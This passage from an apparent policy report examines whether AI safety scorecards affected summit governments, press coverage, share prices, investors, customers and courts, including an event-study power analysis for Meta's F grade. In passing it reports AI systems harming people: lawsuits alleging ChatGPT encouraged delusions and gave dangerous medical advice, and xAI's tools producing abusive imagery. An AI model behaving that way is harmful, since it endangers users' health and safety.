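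The declaration that followed on 21 February was equally cautious. Its signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" (quoted in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, 2026). India had delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures, and 86 countries, including the United States and China, had signed by the time it was published. The Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

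Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in focus from safety to the spread and adoption of AI. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the summit declaration for setting out principles without a way to hold anyone to them, and proposes that a new UN dialogue in Geneva supply measurable indicators. The scorecards are in effect sets of such indicators, and several were available to the hosts in Delhi.

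Anthropic's revised safety policy, which ended its unconditional pause commitment, took effect on 24 February, five days after Vaishnaw's announcement. Summit participants could not have questioned the company about a change it had not yet made, but if they had reviewed the Seoul promises, they could have asked each signatory whether it still stood by its pause commitment. None of the four hosts appears to have protested publicly after the new policy came out.

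India was indifferent to the scorecards, even though Modi's government had organised years of reform around the country's position in the World Bank's business ranking. That ranking graded India itself, whereas the scorecards grade companies, most of them foreign ones that India hoped would invest, so its ministers had little to gain by announcing the grades.

### International bodies and other legislators

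The clearest official citation of a scorecard comes from ITU, which has not hosted a summit in this series. Its 2025 governance report describes the Seoul Commitment Tracker under the heading of advancing concrete commitments and identifies it as the work of civil society. ITU therefore treated a nonprofit's tally as the best available account of who had kept the promise, presumably because no government had published one. The citation gave the grades a wider official readership.

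Ministers and peers give more attention to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, and about 100 experts from 30 countries guided it. It came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the Delhi summit, and a peer cited it in the Lords the same day as evidence that AI capabilities were improving faster than expected. The peer asked for a new group of experts to study the consequences. These remarks were about the technology, not the companies' record of keeping promises. Graders may reach summit governments more effectively by getting their evidence into this report than by issuing another press release, since the governments asked for the report. A citation there would still show only that its writers knew of the grades.

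Legislators outside the host countries have mostly reacted to incidents. In September 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI for a second time about the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. Casar (2026) called the company's first response "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he had asked for. In its defence, OpenAI had referred him to assessments by the independent groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated one event rather than grading compliance. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, the documents that graders mark, but the grades have no role in enforcement.

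### Evidence that would settle the question

A single document could overturn the negative finding for any host, such as a briefing note advising a minister to bring up a company's grade, a ministry's letter to a company quoting a scorecard, or a former official's account of a meeting where one was discussed. In the UK, anyone can use freedom of information law to request the papers behind Clark's answers and any messages within the AI Security Institute that mention The Midas Project, SaferAI or the AI Safety Index. The department could withhold some of them, but a reply that it held none would support the negative finding much more strongly than the lack of any mention in Hansard.

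An MP could also quote one company's grade to a minister, name the promise it concerns and ask whether the minister agrees. The questions Clark answered in July 2025 cited no outside assessment of any company, which let her reply with a general expectation. A question about a specific grade would be harder to answer that way, and the reply would also show whether officials had read the scorecard.

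The government still has to tell Onwurah whether it considers voluntary commitments sufficient, and to respond to the business committee's report. To argue that the commitments have worked, it will need evidence of compliance, and the scorecards are the main public source. If it argues that they have failed, it may instead cite the incidents of summer 2026, as both committees did.

For France, the useful evidence would be what the summit's organisers knew on 10 February 2025. They had invited the companies to a summit that was also the deadline for publishing, and their staff probably kept a list of who had published. If that list exists, its date and sources would show whether the French government did its own count, relied on an outside group or did not count at all.

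## Whether press coverage of low grades had measurable consequences

Ministers in the summit countries do not seem to have quoted the grades in public, so press coverage was probably the main way a bad grade could still hurt a company. Journalists did report the grades, including in some of the world's best-known newspapers. But evidence is lacking that companies lost money, staff or customers as a result, and the available method for measuring effects on share prices could not detect a drop of realistic size.

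### Who reported the grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes partial lists of the outlets that featured each earlier edition of its index. The lists name six outlets for December 2024, including TIME, CNBC and TechCrunch; eleven for July 2025, including The Economist, Bloomberg and Fox News; and eleven for December 2025, including The New York Times, the Financial Times and Nature. Scripps News interviewed one of the institute's investigators for a story that local American television stations carried. Axios covered the July 2026 edition when it came out, and eWeek published *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) for business readers a month later.

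An article can appear on these lists even if it barely covers the grades. Fortune, for example, gave the July 2025 grades one paragraph in an article about Grok 4.

SaferAI got less attention. TIME covered its first two rounds and Semafor covered the second, which both outlets reported together with the institute's July 2025 index. The shared release date may have helped SaferAI, because similar findings from two groups are more newsworthy than findings from one.

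The Seoul Commitment Tracker, the only scorecard timed to a summit, reached far fewer people than the Future of Life Institute's grades. The Midas Project sent its press release through EIN Presswire, a distribution service, and the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted it. No major newspaper seems to have reported the grades that February. Both scorecards used letter grades, so the format can't explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it, since reporters had moved on from the Paris summit by the time the tracker's grades came out. The Future of Life Institute also had advantages that a small watchdog lacked, including a panel of well-known professors and a newsletter. The newsletter had more than 44,000 subscribers in the summer of 2025, according to the institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), and more than 70,000 a year later.

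TechCrunch covered the Midas Project's May 2025 notice that xAI had missed one deadline, but it apparently had not covered the group's grades for sixteen companies.

### What readers learned

Customers could learn little from the headlines about which company to avoid. The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025), Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) and Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) all described the industry as a whole. They also focused on existential safety, the domain in which every company does badly. In December 2025 Anthropic's overall score was more than twice Meta's, but the headlines did not mention this gap.

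Most of the coverage blamed the industry as a whole, so a buyer had little reason to switch suppliers. Some outlets did single out companies. Tom's Guide ran the headline "Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard" in December 2024, and a year later Kulp's headline in Fortune named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The Independent reported that Anthropic had scored higher than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the Chinese companies had the lowest grades.

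The effect of the grades is also hard to separate from that of worse news reported with them. In *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches' and no tech firm has AI superintelligence*, Davies (2025) covered the December 2025 edition for Euronews alongside lawsuits over chatbots that had allegedly harmed users' mental health and reports of cyberattacks that used AI. A reader who trusted AI companies less after that article may have been reacting to the lawsuits rather than the grades.

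### How the companies answered

The graded companies mostly ignored reporters at first. Chow's article on SaferAI's first ratings quotes no company. Two months later, TIME sought comment on the first AI Safety Index and got no response from any of the six companies, including Meta, which had the only F.

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the two reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". The spokesperson did not address Campos's criticisms, made to TIME, that Google makes few solid commitments in its policies and that releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information was an "egregious failure". Days before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic had narrowed its promise to protect models from its own insiders, which Campos called "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond.

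By December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had prepared statements that described their safety work in general terms. OpenAI gave Reuters and Davies largely the same text. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically. In July 2026, Mistral went further and objected to the grading method itself.

Companies became somewhat more willing to answer reporters, which suggests that their press offices had noticed the index. But sending a reporter a paragraph about taking safety seriously takes little effort, and no company conceded a finding or promised a change in these replies. Anthropic came first in every edition but did not use these articles to advertise its lead, perhaps because a C+ is not a strong grade.

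### What an event study could detect

Share prices are the most obvious place to look for a cost, because markets react within minutes and the data are public, but they are easy to misread. The caption under Mark Zuckerberg's photograph in Kulp's article on the December 2025 grades describes Meta's stock as having had "a lousy year so far". Meta had also had bad grades all year, but investors had many other reasons to sell.

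An event study tries to remove the other reasons. The researcher takes several months of prices from before the grade and fits the line

R = α + βM + e

Here R is the share's percentage change on a given day, M is the change in the whole market, and e is the part of the share's movement that the market does not explain. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average drift. The abnormal return on the day of the grade is the share's actual movement minus the movement the line predicts. Suppose that β is 1.2, α is close to zero and the market rises by 1%. The line predicts a rise of 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.3% instead, its abnormal return is −1.5%.

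Shares have abnormal returns every day, so the researcher has to ask whether this one is unusually large. The standard deviation of e, written σ, measures the size of an ordinary day's unexplained movement. By the usual 5% standard, a single day's abnormal return is significant only if it is larger than 1.96σ. A true effect of exactly that size would go undetected half the time, because random movements would push the measured return below the threshold as often as above it. An effect has to be about 2.8σ to have an 80% chance of being detected.

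Meta's F in December 2024 is the best candidate for a test. It was the lowest grade in the first edition, it was new to the public, and at least one headline was about Meta alone. Meta was worth roughly $1.6 trillion at the time. A σ of 1.5% is a reasonable assumption for a company like Meta outside earnings days. Because a full study would estimate σ from Meta's own prices, the table also gives results for 1% and 2%.

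The second column covers only 11 December, the day the Future of Life Institute released the grades. The third covers the five trading days from 11 to 17 December because the press coverage was spread over that period. The institute dates IEEE Spectrum's story to 13 December, Tom's Guide's to 16 December, and Fortune's and CNBC's to 17 December. A small effect is harder to find in the longer window because random movements grow in proportion to the square root of the number of days.

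| Ordinary daily movement (σ) | Smallest loss with an 80% chance of detection, one day | The same, five trading days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8%, or $45 billion | 6.3%, or $100 billion |
| 1.5% | 4.2%, or $67 billion | 9.4%, or $150 billion |
| 2% | 5.6%, or $90 billion | 12.5%, or $200 billion |

If the F did cost Meta $1 billion, because a few investors thought a careless company was more likely to face lawsuits or regulation, the loss would be a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. It would also be only 0.06% of Meta's value. With σ at 1.5%, the loss would have to be 67 times larger for a one-day study to have a good chance of detecting it.

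Averaging over many releases reduces the noise, but slowly. The institute has graded Meta four times, and if each grade had the same effect, the smallest average loss a study of all four could detect would be about 2.1%, or $34 billion at Meta's 2024 value. Detecting a loss of $1 billion would take about 4,500 releases, or more than 2,000 years at two releases a year.

Adding other companies does not help much, because only two of the six in the first edition, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had publicly traded shares. The effects of later editions are also harder to isolate. A study of the July 2025 edition could not separate its effect from that of SaferAI's ratings, released the same day. Meta's superintelligence announcement, which the Future of Life Institute noted came too late for that edition's reviewers to consider, also gave investors bigger news about the company's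 AI plans that summer.

If an event study found no effect on Meta's share price, the company could still have lost $10 billion in market value. The study would rule out only a panic among shareholders, which nobody has alleged.

### xAI, SpaceX and the investors

xAI has had some of the lowest grades of any American company, and its owner's stock market listing gives a second way to look for a financial cost. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). AI computing for xAI was one of the main things SpaceX planned to spend the money on, along with its Starlink satellites and its rockets, as Fortune (2026) reported the week before. So investors gave a very large sum to a group that meant to spend part of it on an AI company with a D.

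Companies that offer shares to the public must disclose risks to investors, and SpaceX's filing disclosed several related to xAI. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported SpaceX's warning that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into abusive images made with xAI's tools. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) listed other risks SpaceX had named: the EU's AI Act, the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI, and the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot Grok, which SpaceX said could harm its reputation. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court.

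These accounts tie the risks to investigations, statutes and lawsuits rather than to anyone's rating. SpaceX's filing could still mention a scorecard in its risk section, which a text search would quickly settle. A mention would show that SpaceX's lawyers thought the grades worth including, but not that investors paid less because of them. The reserve, by contrast, is a measurable consequence because it has a dollar figure and a known cause, which was Grok's output.

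Some of the people behind the grades tried to reach investors directly. In May 2026 a group of nonprofits published a letter about xAI's safety record, and WIRED reported their argument that this record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. The signatories included the Midas Project and Encode AI, whose president, Sneha Revanur, has sat on the institute's review panel for every edition. Guidelight AI Standards, founded by two former OpenAI employees, helped write the letter. This is the clearest attempt so far to turn a poor safety record into a financial cost. SpaceX raised its $75 billion a few weeks later, so if the letter put off any buyers, others took their place.

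Shareholders did complain about xAI, but on a different subject. Bloomberg Government reported that four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's paperwork did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left after the acquisition.

### Why a comparison with Anthropic does not help much

Anthropic, the highest-graded company, went public five months after SpaceX. It raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). xAI's latest overall grade was a D at the time of SpaceX's offering, and Anthropic's was a C+ at the time of its own. Anthropic's score on the 4.0 scale was more than twice xAI's, but its offering was only about 8% larger than SpaceX's.

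The two offerings do not show that investors ignore grades. Fortune wrote that SpaceX makes three of every five dollars from Starlink and one from AI, so investors could have marked xAI down heavily and still wanted the shares. The offerings also took place in different markets, and each company decided for itself how much to raise. If the D had reduced demand enough to shrink SpaceX's offering by 1%, the company would have raised $750 million less, but the loss would be undetectable because nobody knows how much SpaceX would have raised with a B.

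A large gap in Anthropic's favour would have been just as hard to interpret, because the companies with the best grades also tend to have the strongest models and the most business customers. Investors value those whether or not they care about safety.

Anthropic's prospectus could show the opposite effect, a benefit from good grades. Anthropic came first in all four editions of the index, so if good grades are worth money, it had an obvious reason to tell investors. If the prospectus cites the index as a strength, that would be the first sign that a company saw commercial value in its grade. If Anthropic left it out, a likely reason is that investors would have asked what the other companies scored and why the winner got only a C+.

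SpaceX's shares will eventually allow an event study of xAI's grades. However, xAI got its F in the July 2026 edition, 25 days after SpaceX listed, which is too little trading history to estimate how the shares normally behave. SpaceX's other businesses would also make any effect on xAI harder to see in the share price.

### Customers, public contracts and staff

The Future of Life Institute's pages on the four editions of the index list press coverage, survey answers and improvements in policy, but no lost customer, cancelled contract or recruit who turned down a job. Neither Tegmark nor the companies' critics have mentioned such a case in their interviews about the index. This lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than a search of contract records or a survey of buyers would provide, but these are the people most likely to know of a case, and the institute would have good reason to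 publicise one.

eWeek presented the July 2026 grades as raising questions about how suppliers govern themselves and control safety. Businesses that buy software often send suppliers a questionnaire about security, and a question about the index could be added without much trouble. Some AI companies already get similar questions about their transparency. The safety grades would probably have most influence on customers who face legal risk themselves, such as banks and hospitals, and least on people who use a free chatbot.

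Governments do not seem to choose suppliers by grade, as Britain's agreements with both Anthropic and Cohere suggest. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The six companies' overall grades ranged from C+ to F. Defence ministries may well care more about whether a model works on their networks than about how a panel rates the developer's plans for superintelligence.

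A grade might matter most in hiring, since researchers who care about safety can choose between employers and are more likely than the public to read the index. But a grade would add little to what they already know. A candidate for a job at xAI in 2024, for example, could have learned from anyone in the field that it had no safety team. Its co-founders' departures in 2026 followed the sale to SpaceX, which is a more likely reason than a D. A grade could still affect people outside the field, such as engineers who had not thought much about safety before they saw a headline.

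### Courts, regulators and public opinion

American states and campaigners sued AI companies several times in 2026, basing the suits on what products did and what executives said. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) describes allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the nonprofits cited company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

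A scorecard could be useful in either case. A state that accuses OpenAI of overstating its safety could point to the low grade an expert panel had publicly given the company and argue that it had been warned. The full complaints may do this in passing, which a search for the index's name would show. But plaintiffs do not need a grade to make the allegations these accounts describe, and a company's own statements are stronger evidence against it than an outside expert's opinion.

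Regulators have reacted to specific harms. Reuters reported that the inquiries SpaceX disclosed concern advertising, consumer protection and the distribution of harmful content. The abusive images would have drawn those agencies' attention even if nobody had graded xAI.

The effect on public opinion is harder to assess. Tegmark told Davies in December 2025 that there was an unprecedented backlash against uncontrolled superintelligence, and cited a petition his institute had organised that October. Thousands of public figures signed it, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, but their signatures do not show that they had read the grades. To measure the effect, a poll would have to ask people before and after a release whether they had heard of the index and which company they thought was safest. Without those questions, any change in trust could come from the lawsuits, the cyberattacks or people's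 own experience of chatbots.

### Data that would settle the point

The cheapest test would copy Doshi, Kelley and Simmons's experiment on how investors respond to the World Bank's ranking. A researcher could describe the same fictional AI supplier to 450 people who buy software for businesses, telling a random third that it had a C+, another third that it had an F, and the rest nothing about grades. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in willingness to buy. Like the original, it would measure only what people say, but it would show whether an F could matter to buyers.

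Usage data would reflect real decisions more closely. Some services sell access to many companies' models, and their customers can switch models in minutes. Such a service could compare each company's share of usage in the weeks before and after several sets of grades came out, to see whether customers left the companies with the lowest grades. New models would affect usage much more than grades would, so the service would have to leave out weeks in which a new model appeared.

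The lawsuits may produce the best evidence about individual companies. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a court could order OpenAI or xAI to hand over messages about its safety record. An email from a large customer asking about a D grade, or from a recruiter reporting that a candidate had mentioned it, would show harm to the company that cannot be seen in share prices.
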